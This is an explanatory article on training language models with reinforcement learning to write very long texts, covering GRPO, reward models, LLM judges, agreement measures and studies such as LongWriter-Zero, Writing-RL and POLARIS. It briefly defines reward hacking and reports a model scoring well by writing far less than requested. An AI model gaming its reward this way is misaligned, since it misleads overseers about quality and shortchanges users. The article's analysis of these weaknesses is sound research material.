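# Reinforcement learning for very long text, and how far language models can be trusted to judge it

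## What is ultra-long text generation, and how does a model learn from reward?

In ultra-long text generation, a large language model (LLM) answers a single request with one continuous text of thousands to tens of thousands of words. People request stories, multi-section reports, legal drafts and teaching materials of this length. There is no agreed minimum length, but *LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses 2,000 words. Some developers now train models for this task with reinforcement learning, in which they score the texts a model writes and adjust the model so that it is more likely to write texts like those that scored well.

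Wu and colleagues list what tends to go wrong at this length: phrases recur, the text contradicts itself, the topic drifts, neighbouring sentences stop fitting together, and the structure can collapse. A model may also stop early, writing 1,500 words when asked for 10,000. Most of these faults can't be seen by reading one passage alone. A paragraph may read well even if it repeats one from 3,000 words earlier, and so may a scene in which a character telephones her sister, even if an earlier chapter said she was an only child. Correcting these faults requires considering the text as a whole, because they lie in the relation between distant parts.

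### Learning from examples

A language model writes in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the request and the text so far. The software draws one token, appends it and repeats. *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a sequence of decisions in which the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the episode ends when the model produces an end token or reaches a length limit. A 10,000-word story takes about 13,000 of these decisions.

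After a model is first trained on very large collections of text, developers use supervised fine-tuning to teach it to answer requests. They collect requests paired with good answers and adjust the model's parameters so that each token of the example answer becomes more probable given the tokens before it. The model learns to imitate the length of the examples as well as their style.

*LongWriter* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed how strong that effect is. The researchers asked eight models, four proprietary and four open, for texts of 1,000 to 30,000 words. None could write much more than 2,000, and when the request exceeded 10,000 words, the average length fell because the models refused more often. The researchers suspected that the fine-tuning examples caused this limit. They took 180,000 of the examples behind the chat model GLM-4 and built three training sets by dropping every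 answer longer than 500, 1,000 or 2,000 words. The same base model, trained separately on each set, wrote at most about 600, 900 and 1,800 words. The second and third sets differed by less than 2% of the data, but the maximum length doubled, which strongly suggests that the length of the longest examples sets the limit.

The remedy was to supply longer examples, but few existed, so Bai and colleagues had GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, write them in two stages. It first drafted a plan with a main point and a word count for every paragraph. Then it wrote the paragraphs one at a time, with all the earlier text included in each prompt. This produced 6,000 examples of 2,000 to 32,000 words. Models of 8 and 9 billion parameters, fine-tuned on a mixture of these and ordinary examples, could write 10,000 to 20,000 words. Fewer than 100 of the new examples reached 20,000 words, which probably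 explains the new limit.

The 2,000-word limit has therefore been overcome, although *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026), a paper on "length volatility", suggests that control over length is still a research subject. Fine-tuning did not solve the problem of quality, and Wu and colleagues attribute this to two limits of the method.

The first is that the examples come from existing models, which caps the quality and narrows the range of style. GPT-4o's planned texts occasionally restated earlier paragraphs or kept summing up, and training by imitation makes such habits more likely. On the quality scale that Bai and colleagues used, GPT-4o with the planning method scored 91.6 out of 100, and the 9-billion-parameter model trained on its texts scored 82.3. This is only loose evidence of a cap, because the student was probably a much weaker model to begin with and GPT-4o also did the scoring,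 which the researchers flagged as possibly unfair. They also tried replacing the synthetic examples with 6,000 long human-written texts from pretraining data, and had a model invent a fitting instruction for each. The resulting model followed length requests slightly worse than one trained with no long examples. They blamed messy web text and instructions unlike those that real users write.

The other limit of fine-tuning is that its training objective has no explicit term that measures coherence or consistent structure. The objective adds up how improbable the model rated each next token in the example, and a token that begins a contradiction counts no more than a comma. There is still an implicit signal, because each prediction depends on all the earlier text, so a model that tracks the story will predict better. Bai and colleagues found some sign of this in their models' long outputs,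 where two other language models predicted the later parts better than the early parts, as one would expect if the later parts built on what came before.

They also went beyond imitation by training the model on its own scored texts. For each of about 4,000 writing instructions, they sampled four texts from their fine-tuned model, scored them, and trained the model to favour the best over one of the other three. Human annotators preferred the resulting model's texts to its predecessor's in 58% of comparisons. The improvement can't be attributed to these pairs alone, because the training mixture also included some 50,000 preference examples from GLM-4's chat data.

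### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, because it can be seen as a rule for choosing the next token. For a given request, the policy writes a complete text, called a rollout, and something outside the policy gives that text a number, called the reward. An update then changes the policy's parameters to make well-rewarded texts more probable. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) explains that fine-tuning works token by token towards a specific answer, whereas training on feedback works on whole responses and teaches the model both what a better response looks like and what to avoid.

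In its simplest form, each update takes the parameter change that would make the rollout more probable and multiplies it by a score for how good the rollout was. A positive score moves the parameters in that direction, and a negative score moves them the opposite way. Long texts make this computationally demanding because the policy has to write every rollout in full before anyone can score it. *UniCreative* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to narratives of up to 12,600 tokens, warns that the computing cost may put such training out of reach for academic laboratories.

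A raw reward makes a poor multiplier. Whether 7 out of 10 is good depends on how hard the request was and how generous the scorer is. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older and widely used algorithm, deals with this by training an additional large model to predict the reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the policy writes several texts for the same request and the group itself supplies the standard of comparison. The advantage A of a text with reward r is

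A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four stories written for one prompt score 6, 7, 7 and 8. The mean is 7, so the deviations are −1, 0, 0 and 1. Their squares average 0.5, so the standard deviation is the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71. Dividing the deviations by it gives advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. The policy becomes less likely to write texts like the first story and more likely to write texts like the fourth, while the two middle stories contribute nothing to the update. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the convention for the standard deviation matters. Dividing the summed squares by three instead of four, as statisticians do for samples, shrinks the outer advantages to ±1.22.

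The formula has side effects that matter when the scores are unreliable. If all four stories score 7, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) If the scores are 6.9, 7, 7 and 7.1, the advantages are again −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, so a difference that may be noise gets the same weight as a difference of a full point. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division for a related reason. Without the division, the advantages would be −0.1, 0, 0 and 0.1 for this group, and −1, 0, 0 and 1 for the earlier group, whose scores differed by full points.

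In the basic form of the method, *DeepSeekMath* assigns the same advantage to every token of a text, so the fourth story's best scene and its weakest paragraph both receive 1.41. Working out which parts of a text earned or lost the reward is the problem of credit assignment, and it gets harder as more tokens share one score. To limit how much the model changes, the full GRPO procedure stops reinforcing a token once its probability has moved far enough in the desired direction, and it usually includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

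### Where the reward comes from

For a mathematics problem, a simple rule can set the reward. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the usual rule, which assigns 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 if it is not. If two answers in a group of four are right, each right answer gets an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer gets −1. Because the check doesn't depend on anyone's taste, a developer can run it millions of times with very little compute.

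A story has no reference answer. A program can count its words or search for repeated sentences, but whether the ending follows from the beginning or anyone would want to read it depends on several qualities at once, and partly on the reader. For these reasons, Wu and colleagues call rule-based rewards generally infeasible for open-ended text. The score has to come from something that approximates a reader's judgment, which developers build in two main ways.

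The older way is a reward model, a model trained on human preferences to give a text a numerical score. People see two texts written for the same prompt and say which is better, and the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, turns these choices into scores. It assumes that every text has a hidden strength, and that the chance of text i beating text j is i's share of their combined strength. If the strength is e raised to the power of a score r, the formula becomes

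P(i preferred to j) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j))

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring text's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training starts from an ordinary language model with a small added layer that converts the model's internal state, usually at the last token, into a single number, the score. For each pair, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text the human chose. The loss is 0.31 if the model scored that text one point above the other, and 1.31 if it scored it one point below. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss, and over thousands of adjustments the scores come to match the human choices more closely.

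Only differences between scores matter here, since adding 5 to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Such a shift doesn't affect GRPO either, because it subtracts the group mean. Lambert calls this model of preferences a useful approximation that often works well. It is a fairly drastic approximation for fiction, because a single strength per text can't represent one reader who wants plot and another who wants prose. The most common practice also discards how strongly the reader preferred the winner. The policy may exploit whatever the reward model fails to capture, raising the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. This is called reward hacking.

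The newer method, using an LLM judge, needs no preference data. A developer prompts a large language model to evaluate a text, often with a rubric, which is a written list of criteria that may carry points. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) classifies the ways to ask a judge for an evaluation, three of which matter most for long texts.

- In scoring, the judge sees one text and returns a number, perhaps from 1 to 5, 1 to 10 or 0 to 100. The quality figures in *LongWriter* came from GPT-4o scoring each text on relevance, accuracy, coherence, clarity, breadth and depth, and reading experience, and the researchers averaged the six.
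- In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two texts and names the better one. Some prompts allow a tie, and some distinguish a tie between two good texts from a tie between two bad ones.
- In list-wise ranking, the judge puts several texts in order. A developer can also assemble a ranking from pairwise verdicts by counting wins, at the price of 6 comparisons for four texts and 28 for eight.

Scoring provides the one number per rollout that GRPO requires, but a judge that gives only whole numbers will produce many ties, and the model learns nothing from a group whose rollouts all get the same score. Gu and colleagues review research in which LLM judges agree with people more closely when comparing texts than when scoring them, and they warn that small changes in the prompt can change the result. Lambert reports that prompted judges tend to do worse than purpose-trained reward models on benchmarks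 made to test reward models. The appeal of prompted judges is convenience, since a developer can change the criteria by rewriting a paragraph.

### Measuring agreement

The more often a reward model or judge agrees with human readers, the more we can trust it. Researchers report this agreement in several ways that are easy to confuse.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the same text as the human reader. Random guessing gets 50% with two options, 33% if a tie is also allowed, and 25% if there are two kinds of tie, so an accuracy of 55% is barely better than chance with two options but well above it with four. The highest achievable accuracy is often below 100%, because readers disagree with each other. When more than one rating of the same text is defensible, which is called rating indeterminacy, a judge can differ from the recorded answer without being wrong.

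Rank correlation compares two orderings of the same texts. It runs from 1 for identical orders, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for exact reversal. Kendall's version counts the pairs of texts that the two orderings place in the same order and subtracts the pairs they place in opposite orders, then divides by the total number of pairs. If a reader ranks four stories A, B, C, D and the judge ranks them A, C, B, D, they agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, which gives (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Spearman's version uses the distances between ranks and gives 0.8 for the same case, so a Kendall figure can't be compared directly with a Spearman figure. Both use only the order of the texts, so neither shows whether a judge is too generous to all of them.

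Chance-corrected measures account for the agreement raters would reach by chance, which is high when most texts get the same rating. If two raters each call 90% of texts "good" at random, they will agree on 82% of texts on average, so an observed agreement of 85% is only slightly better than chance. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (0.85 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to more than two raters, missing ratings and ordered scales, on which a 7 against an 8 should count as a smaller disagreement than a 2 against a 9.

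## What do developers reward when there is no right answer?

The reward designs developers have published for creative and long-form writing since 2025 differ mainly in how they use a second model to judge quality. That model may score a single text, compare it with another, explain a preference, or apply a detailed rubric.

### Separate rewards for length, quality and format

Wu and colleagues trained their model, LongWriter-Zero, with three rewards at once. The length reward depends on a range of acceptable word counts, which a separate language model, QwQ-32B, predicts for each request. If the request names a number, the range runs from 10% below it to 10% above it, so a request for 3,000 words has a range of 2,700 to 3,300. Otherwise QwQ-32B estimates a range from the kind of text, such as 800 to 1,000 words for a high-school essay. For a text of n words, a range from L to U and a maximum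 of M, the reward is

n / L, if n is below L

1, if n lies between L and U

(M − n) / (M − U), if n is above U

Suppose the range is 2,700 to 3,300 words and the maximum is 6,000. A text of 2,000 words earns 2,000/2,700, or 0.74. A text of 3,000 words earns 1, and one of 5,000 words earns 1,000/2,700, or 0.37. Because the reward rises steadily up to the target, a policy that can only write 500 words still earns more for writing 600, so it can gradually learn to write longer texts. However, the range can fail to match the request. QwQ-32B is instructed to turn "at least 2,000 words" into a range of 2,000 to 2,200, so a 3,000-word answer would lose reward even though it does what the user asked.

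The writing reward comes from a reward model built on Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba. Wu and colleagues trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss on human-labelled pairs, and its single score is meant to cover fluency, coherence and helpfulness. They acknowledge that it does not try to check facts in detail, which matters more for a report or a legal draft than for fiction.

The format reward checks that the output contains exactly one block of planning followed by one block of finished text. It also penalises passages that repeat each other's meaning. Without this penalty, the policy could satisfy the length reward by writing nearly the same paragraph ten times. The penalty still missed some lightly reworded repetition.

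GRPO needs a single advantage for each text, so the three rewards have to be combined, and a plain average would mostly reflect the reward with the widest scale. For example, if length is scored from 0 to 100 and quality from 0 to 1, text A with 70 for length and 0.9 for quality averages 35.5, while text B with 80 and 0.5 averages 40.3. B wins despite its much lower quality. Wu and colleagues therefore rescale each reward within its group to run from −1 to 1, compute an advantage for each reward, and average the three advantages. In the example, A would get −1 for length and 1 for quality, and B would get the reverse, so they would tie.

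When every text in a group falls within the target length range, the length advantages are all zero, and only quality and format separate the texts. Otherwise, rescaling can magnify small differences, as GRPO's division by the standard deviation does, so length scores of 0.98 and 1.00 can count as much as a clear difference in quality. Equal weights are also debatable, since few readers would say that layout matters as much as the writing.

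### How much the rewards explain

Wu and colleagues began with the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, which had no fine-tuning on example answers. They took requests from two public collections of chatbot conversations and kept those that called for long, high-quality answers. Training ran for 150 steps on 64 GPUs, with 32 requests per step and up to 14,000 tokens per rollout. They used GRPO without its usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

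They also varied two other parts of the method. In the "thinking" versions, the model is prompted to plan the piece before writing it, and the plan is not evaluated. In the version with continued pretraining, the base model was trained on another 30 billion tokens, mostly from Chinese and English books, before reinforcement learning began.

Two automatic tests measured the results. WritingBench has 1,200 writing requests, and a small model trained on human ratings scores each answer from 1 to 10. Arena-Write, which the researchers built, has 100 requests. Qwen2.5-72B compares the tested model's answers with those of six other models, and the wins and losses determine an Elo rating, as in chess. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a 400-point lead has 10 to 1 odds of winning a comparison.

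| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | WritingBench | Arena-Write Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on long examples | 8.08 | 964 |
| Reinforcement learning, no thinking | 8.04 | 668 |
| Reinforcement learning with thinking | 8.12 | 1221 |
| The same, after continued pretraining | 8.69 | 1447 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning clearly outperforms fine-tuning, but their results support this only for the versions that plan before writing. Without that planning, the model trained on the three rewards did no better than the fine-tuned model on WritingBench and much worse on Arena-Write. LongWriter-Zero's success therefore depended on planning as well as on the rewards.

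Thinking helped more on Arena-Write, while continued pretraining helped more on WritingBench. Thinking added 553 Elo points on Arena-Write and 0.08 on WritingBench, compared with 226 Elo points and 0.57 for continued pretraining. When the model was fine-tuned instead of trained with reinforcement learning, continued pretraining raised its Arena-Write score only from 964 to 971. This suggests that reinforcement learning can draw on abilities in the base model that a fixed set of examples doesn't bring out. Planning also helps only up to a point. The plans grew longer during training and then levelled off, which the researchers attribute to the fact that drafting whole paragraphs in a plan uses up space without improving the text.

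The final model scored 8.69 on WritingBench, about the same as the much larger Qwen3-235B at 8.68. Its weakest category was literature and art, where it scored 8.4 and Qwen3-235B scored 8.7. On Arena-Write it led Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 by 104 points. That result calls for some caution because the test's judge and the writing reward model both derive from Qwen2.5-72B, so a policy trained to score well with the reward model may have an advantage with the judge.

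The researchers therefore had GPT-4.1, from a different developer, compare LongWriter-Zero with six strong models on 200 requests. They showed it each pair of responses in both orders. LongWriter-Zero won more than 62% of comparisons against the strongest rivals and up to 98.2% against the weakest. Three annotators with undergraduate degrees then compared LongWriter-Zero with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. They also preferred LongWriter-Zero overall, but called more ties than GPT-4.1 did, which lowered LongWriter-Zero's win rate.

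Wu and colleagues describe their approach as needing no annotated or synthetic data, which is true only of example answers. The writing reward still depends on people's labels for pairs of texts, and the approach can only be as good as those labels.

### Comparing each text with a reference

Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Writing-RL* that a reward model that scores texts one at a time doesn't adapt its standard as the policy improves, and that judges scoring each text alone are poor at telling good texts from slightly better ones. They instead have a judge compare the policy's text with a reference text written for the same request. The reward is 1 if the judge prefers the policy's text, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the reference.

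The judge was Qwen-Plus, a commercial model whose verdicts matched human ones 75% of the time in the researchers' check. LLM judges tend to favour whichever text they read first, so the researchers always put the policy's text second. This made it harder for the policy to win, and it meant they didn't have to run every comparison in both orders.

The outcome depends heavily on how good the reference is. Lei and colleagues tested this with a model that scored 83.71 on WritingBench (here on a 100-point scale) before reinforcement learning. When they always used the best available reference, the model's score fell to 82.51. The model almost never beat the reference early in training, and a reward that is nearly always 0 gives it little to learn from. References from Qwen-Plus raised the score to 86.98. References that the model had written itself raised it to 86.80, but the model soon beat them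 so regularly that it stopped improving.

One solution is to make the references harder as the policy improves. For each request, the references are answers from the untrained policy and four stronger models: Qwen-Plus, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. A separate model grades and ranks these answers. The policy starts against the weakest, which is usually about as good as its own first attempt. When it wins, it faces the next answer in the ranking the next time that request comes up. Each request advances at its own pace, so the policy may face the best reference for a business letter while it's still trying to beat the weakest one for a short story.

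The researchers also use these grades to choose which requests to train on. For each request, they subtract the policy's grade from the best grade of any rival and treat the difference as room for improvement. They discard requests on which every rival did badly, since the request itself may be faulty, and keep those with the largest differences. This left 1,500 requests from each of two existing datasets. Training on requests chosen this way gave a WritingBench score of 86.98, compared with 86.29 for choosing the most difficult requests and 85.91 for using them all.

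Lei and colleagues applied the full method to models already fine-tuned for writing and averaged their scores on three writing benchmarks. The average rose from 82.17 to 84.49 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 85.99 to 88.53 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 84.04 to 87.29 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Fine-tuning the smaller Qwen model on twice as many examples produced no such gain, nor did fine-tuning it on the high-quality references; it scored 82.00 in both cases. In a separate test on 100 requests, human annotators preferred the new models' texts to those of the best fine-tuned competitors more often than not.

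The pairwise comparison probably accounts for most of the improvement. On WritingBench, a judge that scored each text alone raised the smaller Qwen model's score only from 83.71 to 84.50, while the pairwise reward raised it to 86.98. The evidence for the moving references is weaker. Training without any schedule gave an average of 83.41 across the three benchmarks, a fixed two-stage schedule gave 83.83, and the moving references gave 84.49. Repeated evaluations of the last two varied by about half a point, so the differences are not much larger than the noise. Changing the judge or the algorithm made little difference. Replacing Qwen-Plus with DeepSeek-V3 gave 84.30, and replacing PPO with GRPO gave 84.51.

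Reinforcement learning also improved reasoning about very long inputs, which the researchers hadn't trained for. Fine-tuning for writing had lowered the smaller Qwen model's score on LongBench v2, a test of this skill, from 29.6 to 27.6, and reinforcement learning raised it to 31.8. The Llama model showed the same pattern. Lei and colleagues suggest that writing a coherent long text takes a similar skill, because the model has to keep track of everything it has already written.

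This design needs a stock of good references, which cost about $609 in fees to other models' providers. Judging adds about $54 in fees for each training run. A text earns 1 whether it wins narrowly or completely. Once the policy can reliably beat the best reference for a request, it can learn nothing more from that request.

### Rewards that come with reasons

A reward model's score or a judge's bare verdict doesn't show why one text is better. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, trained a generative reward model, which writes an analysis before choosing between two possible continuations of a story. The model's input includes the story's background, characters and outline, and its analysis covers qualities such as coherence, originality and consistency of character.

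Although a story has no right answer, a verdict on which of two stories is better can be marked right or wrong once a person has chosen between them. This allowed Li and colleagues to train the judge itself with a simple right-or-wrong reward. They started with more than 4,000 pairs that professional screenwriters had labelled without giving reasons. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied reasons by analysing each pair twice, once in each order. The researchers kept an analysis only if both verdicts matched the screenwriter's. About 1,400 pairs passed, roughly a third. On the rest, even a strong model like Gemini disagreed with the screenwriter or changed its verdict when the order changed.

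After fine-tuning on these analyses, the model trained on the remaining pairs and on new pairs that several strong models had judged unanimously in both orders. Each verdict earned 1 if it matched the label and −1 if it did not. Verdicts that were confident and wrong, or uncertain and right, counted 1.5 times as much as usual, while those that were confident and right counted half as much. This weighting was meant to focus training on what the model had not yet learned.

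On 500 new pairs labelled by screenwriters, the largest version, with 32 billion parameters, agreed with the experts 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A conventional Bradley-Terry reward model of the same size scored 54.1%, which on 500 pairs is hard to distinguish from guessing. Even the 7-billion-parameter generative version reached 64.5%. Writing out reasons therefore seems to help a great deal on this task, although a judge that disagrees with the experts on almost a third of pairs still gives a noisy training signal.

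GRPO needs a reward for each text, but this model only compares two. Li and colleagues therefore pick one story from the group at random and compare all the others with it. The winners get 1, the losers get −1, and the story they picked gets 0. With four stories that rank A, B, C, D, picking B gives A a reward of 1 and both C and D a reward of −1. Picking D gives A, B and C the same reward, so the policy learns nothing about their order. The method needs three comparisons for four stories instead of six, but it loses part of the ranking. The policy doesn't receive the written analysis either, so the analysis can only help by making the verdict more accurate.

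The researchers used this reward to train a 72-billion-parameter story model, and annotators compared its stories with those of other models on 300 new prompts. The annotators preferred it to its fine-tuned starting point in 72.4% of cases. They preferred it to Gemini 2.5 Pro in 59.1% of cases and Gemini in 25.4%, and the rest were ties. Its win rate was 62.7% against a model that differed only in being trained with the conventional reward model. This is good evidence that a more accurate reward produces better stories, but only for short ones. The training stories ran to at most 2,000 characters, so the results don't show that the judge could follow a plot through 10,000 words.

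A comparison on even shorter texts gives less reason to prefer one type of reward. In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Chinese greetings for festivals and other occasions, and compared a trained reward model with a prompted LLM judge. They produced 7,896 preference pairs for the reward model through a debate in which one language model argued for a greeting, another argued against it, a third gave a verdict and a fourth reviewed the verdict.

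They improved the judge's prompt through another kind of contest. One model wrote bad greetings that were hard to recognise as bad, and the judge tried to spot them. When the judge made a mistake, another model diagnosed the error and suggested how to improve the prompt. The finished judge gave acceptable greetings a 1 and unacceptable ones a 0.

Wei and colleagues conclude that the judge is the better reward. Human experts rated 95.0% of the greetings for common occasions as excellent when the judge supplied the reward, and 94.6% when the reward model did. For less common occasions, the figures were 92.4% and 91.2%. These gaps are very small, and only the reward-model version was fine-tuned first, because training with the reward model alone did not converge. When both versions were fine-tuned first, the reward model scored higher, with 94.6% against 93.0% for common occasions and 91.2%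 against 90.2% for less common ones.

The results support the narrower claim that a prompted judge can save a developer the work of fine-tuning and building preference data. The two approaches were about equal in quality. Li and colleagues got a different result, but their conventional reward model was a weak baseline, barely better than chance. A reward's accuracy probably matters more than its type.

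### A detailed rubric for whole stories

For texts of several thousand words, *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) combined a strong general-purpose judge with an unusually detailed rubric. The aim was to improve a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, without first training a reward model, and a run cost just under $500. The project used 1,388 stories from published anthologies, none longer than 4,000 words. Gemini 3 Flash invented a writing prompt to fit each story and also served as the judge during training.

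The rubric scores merits and faults separately. Six dimensions add up to 100 points for qualities that a story has to sustain: fulfilling the prompt, narrative arc and pacing, depth of character, a distinctive voice, vivid scenes, and thematic and emotional richness. Ten others deduct up to 151 points for faults that a judge can usually locate in the text, such as contradictions, generic language, weak dialogue, drift, or summary in place of a scene. The judge can add or deduct up to 8 more points for anything the rubric doesn't cover. A story with 70 points for its merits, 25 for its faults, a bonus of 3 and an extra deduction of 2 scores 70 − 25 + 3 − 2 = 46. Dividing by the maximum of 108 gives 0.43.

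The researchers compared machine-written stories with human ones to find what language models do badly, and added deductions for stock phrases and predictable plots. They added another for overwrought language after models trained to increase their merits began to produce it. This kind of rubric is easy to revise, but it can only penalise faults that someone has noticed or that the judge finds on its own.

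The final reward also subtracts penalties for repetition, for missing the requested length and for empty output. Counting faults may score short stories too highly, because they have fewer sentences in which anything can go wrong. To correct for this, the researchers multiply the reward by the square root of the ratio of the length written to the length requested, with a minimum multiplier of 0.15. A 1,000-word story written for a 4,000-word request therefore keeps half its reward.

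### Adding a human story to the group

As training proceeds, the rollouts for a prompt may become similar and receive similar scores, which leaves GRPO with little to reinforce. Rajendhran and colleagues address this by adding the original human story to each group, a technique they call human-reference injection. The policy writes five stories, and the human story is the sixth. The judge scores all six with the same rubric. The software feeds the human text to the policy and computes the probability the policy assigns to each token, and the update can then make those tokens more probable.

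Suppose the five rollouts earn 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50, and the human story earns 0.65. The mean (0.40) and standard deviation (0.071) come from the rollouts alone. The best rollout gets an advantage of 0.10/0.071, or 1.41. The human story would get 0.25/0.071, or 3.54, but the researchers multiply this by a weight that rises from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 training steps. At full weight, its advantage is also 1.41, so the policy moves towards the human story about as strongly as towards the best rollout. Including the human story in the mean and standard deviation would have reduced the best rollout's advantage to 0.51.

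When the rollouts' scores are closer together, the standard deviation shrinks and the human story's advantage grows, so the group still provides a training signal. But the human story doesn't help identify the best of five near-identical rollouts. In effect, the technique adds some imitation to reinforcement learning, and imitation can lead to memorisation. When the researchers gave the trained model the planning notes from its training data and the opening of a story, it reproduced the next 2,048 tokens verbatim 6 to 7% of the time. With only the writing prompt, it never did so in 500 attempts.

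### What the rubric and the human stories added

To separate the effects, Rajendhran and colleagues also trained two other versions of the same starting model, one by fine-tuning on the human stories and one by plain GRPO with six rollouts per group and no human story. They tested all the versions on 180 new prompts for stories of 1,000 to 12,000 words. GPT-5.4 applied the rubric in this test, and the policy had not been trained on its scores.

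The starting model scored 18.5. Fine-tuning reduced this to −60.6, and the model then wrote far more than it was asked to. Plain GRPO scored 49.7, and the full method, POLARIS-9B, scored 52.1. On requests for 8,000 to 12,000 words, plain GRPO scored 37.7 and POLARIS-9B scored 44.1. Almost all of the overall improvement came from reinforcement learning with the rubric and its penalties. The human stories added 2.4 points overall and 6.4 points on the longest requests.

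Even that small addition of 2.4 points is uncertain, because the researchers trained each model with only one random seed and can't say how much the scores would change if they repeated the training. The longest requests also made up only 30 of the 180 prompts. The researchers note that earlier work on creative writing, including LongWriter-Zero and Writing-RL, also relied on single seeds. A lucky run could explain a difference of 2.4 points, but the jump from 18.5 to about 50 is much too large for that.

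The longest training story was 4,000 words, and the scores by requested length show what happened beyond that. The last column is the number of words written divided by the number requested.

| Stories | All lengths | 4,000–8,000 words | 8,000–12,000 words | Written/requested at 8,000–12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 18.5 | 8.7 | −11.8 | 0.88 |
| POLARIS-9B | 52.1 | 48.2 | 44.1 | 0.72 |
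| Qwen3.5-27B | 42.8 | 38.7 | 24.6 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 51.4 | 49.7 | 47.1 | 0.36 |
| Human-written | 68.7 | 68.2 | 71.4 | 1.00 |

The starting model came fairly close to the requested length, but its quality collapsed. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, kept its quality by writing about a third of what the prompt requested. The judge didn't know the requested length, so Gemma lost no points for writing less. POLARIS-9B kept most of its quality while writing 72% of the requested length. That is a better compromise than the other open models managed, although training made its longest stories shorter relative to the request. The scale shouldn't be taken too literally, because GPT-5.4 gave its own stories 72.4, more than it gave the human ones.

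These scores use the same rubric as the training reward, and a model can improve on a rubric without improving for readers. On EQ-Bench Longform, whose rubric partly overlaps with that one, the starting model scored 42.6, plain GRPO 58.2 and POLARIS-9B 59.8. The gain from reinforcement learning carried over to this second rubric, and the extra gain from human stories was again small. On LongBench-Write, which covers other kinds of writing, plain GRPO scored slightly higher than POLARIS-9B, 82.1 against 81.2.

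The researchers also had two people rate 60 texts without knowing which model had written them. With ties counted as half a win, POLARIS-9B won 67.5% of comparisons with its starting model (95% confidence interval 55% to 80%) and 51.2% of comparisons with Qwen3.5-27B, a model three times its size (41% to 61%). The two raters agreed with each other only moderately. Still, the improvement over the starting model appears to be real. POLARIS-9B and the larger model came out about even, although the automatic judge had scored POLARIS-9B clearly higher. The prompts came from two other benchmarks, so the raters did not test the finding about stories of 8,000 to 12,000 words.

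Their comments were more specific than the scores. They praised the model's voice and its commitment to the prompt. Although the rubric deducts points for incoherence and overwrought language, they found some of the prose heavy and overloaded with jargon, and they kept finding contradictory details and confusing transitions.

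## Why does one score for a long text teach the model so little?

Suppose a policy writes a story of 14,000 tokens, or about 10,500 words, and one 50-token sentence contradicts the plot. That sentence is only 0.36% of the text, but plain GRPO gives every token the same advantage. The update therefore makes the contradiction more probable if the story still scores highest in its group, and if the story scores lowest, it also makes the other 13,950 tokens, which had no such error, less probable.

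Training works because it averages over many stories. Contradictions turn up somewhat more often in low-scoring texts than in high-scoring ones, so over thousands of rollouts the updates discourage them, while the undeserved credit and blame for other passages mostly cancel out. The difference in frequency shrinks as texts get longer. To illustrate this roughly, divide the story into 280 sentences of 50 tokens each, and assume that they contribute equally and independently to its quality. Each sentence then accounts for 1/280 of the variance in the story's quality, so the correlation between the two is 0.06. In a five-sentence answer, it would be 0.45. A glaring contradiction probably matters more to a reader than an average sentence does, but the policy still has to learn about it from a score that mostly reflects the rest of the story.

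### Errors in the score

So far the example assumes that the reward measures quality perfectly. Suppose instead that the true quality of the texts in a group has a standard deviation of 0.1, and that the judge's error has a standard deviation of 0.2. If the errors have nothing to do with quality, the variances add up:

variance of the reward = 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05

Only 0.01 of this 0.05, or a fifth, reflects quality, so the correlation between reward and quality is the square root of 0.2, about 0.45. If quality and error are both normally distributed, such a judge ranks two texts from the group correctly about 65% of the time. For a single sentence in the 280-sentence story, the correlation with the reward falls from 0.06 to 0.03.

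Averaging several judgments helps if their errors are independent. Averaging four cuts the error variance from 0.04 to 0.01, so half of the variance in the reward reflects quality. The correlation rises to about 0.71, and the averaged score orders 75% of pairs correctly. Sixteen judgments would raise the correlation to 0.89 but require 128 calls to the judge for a group of eight stories.

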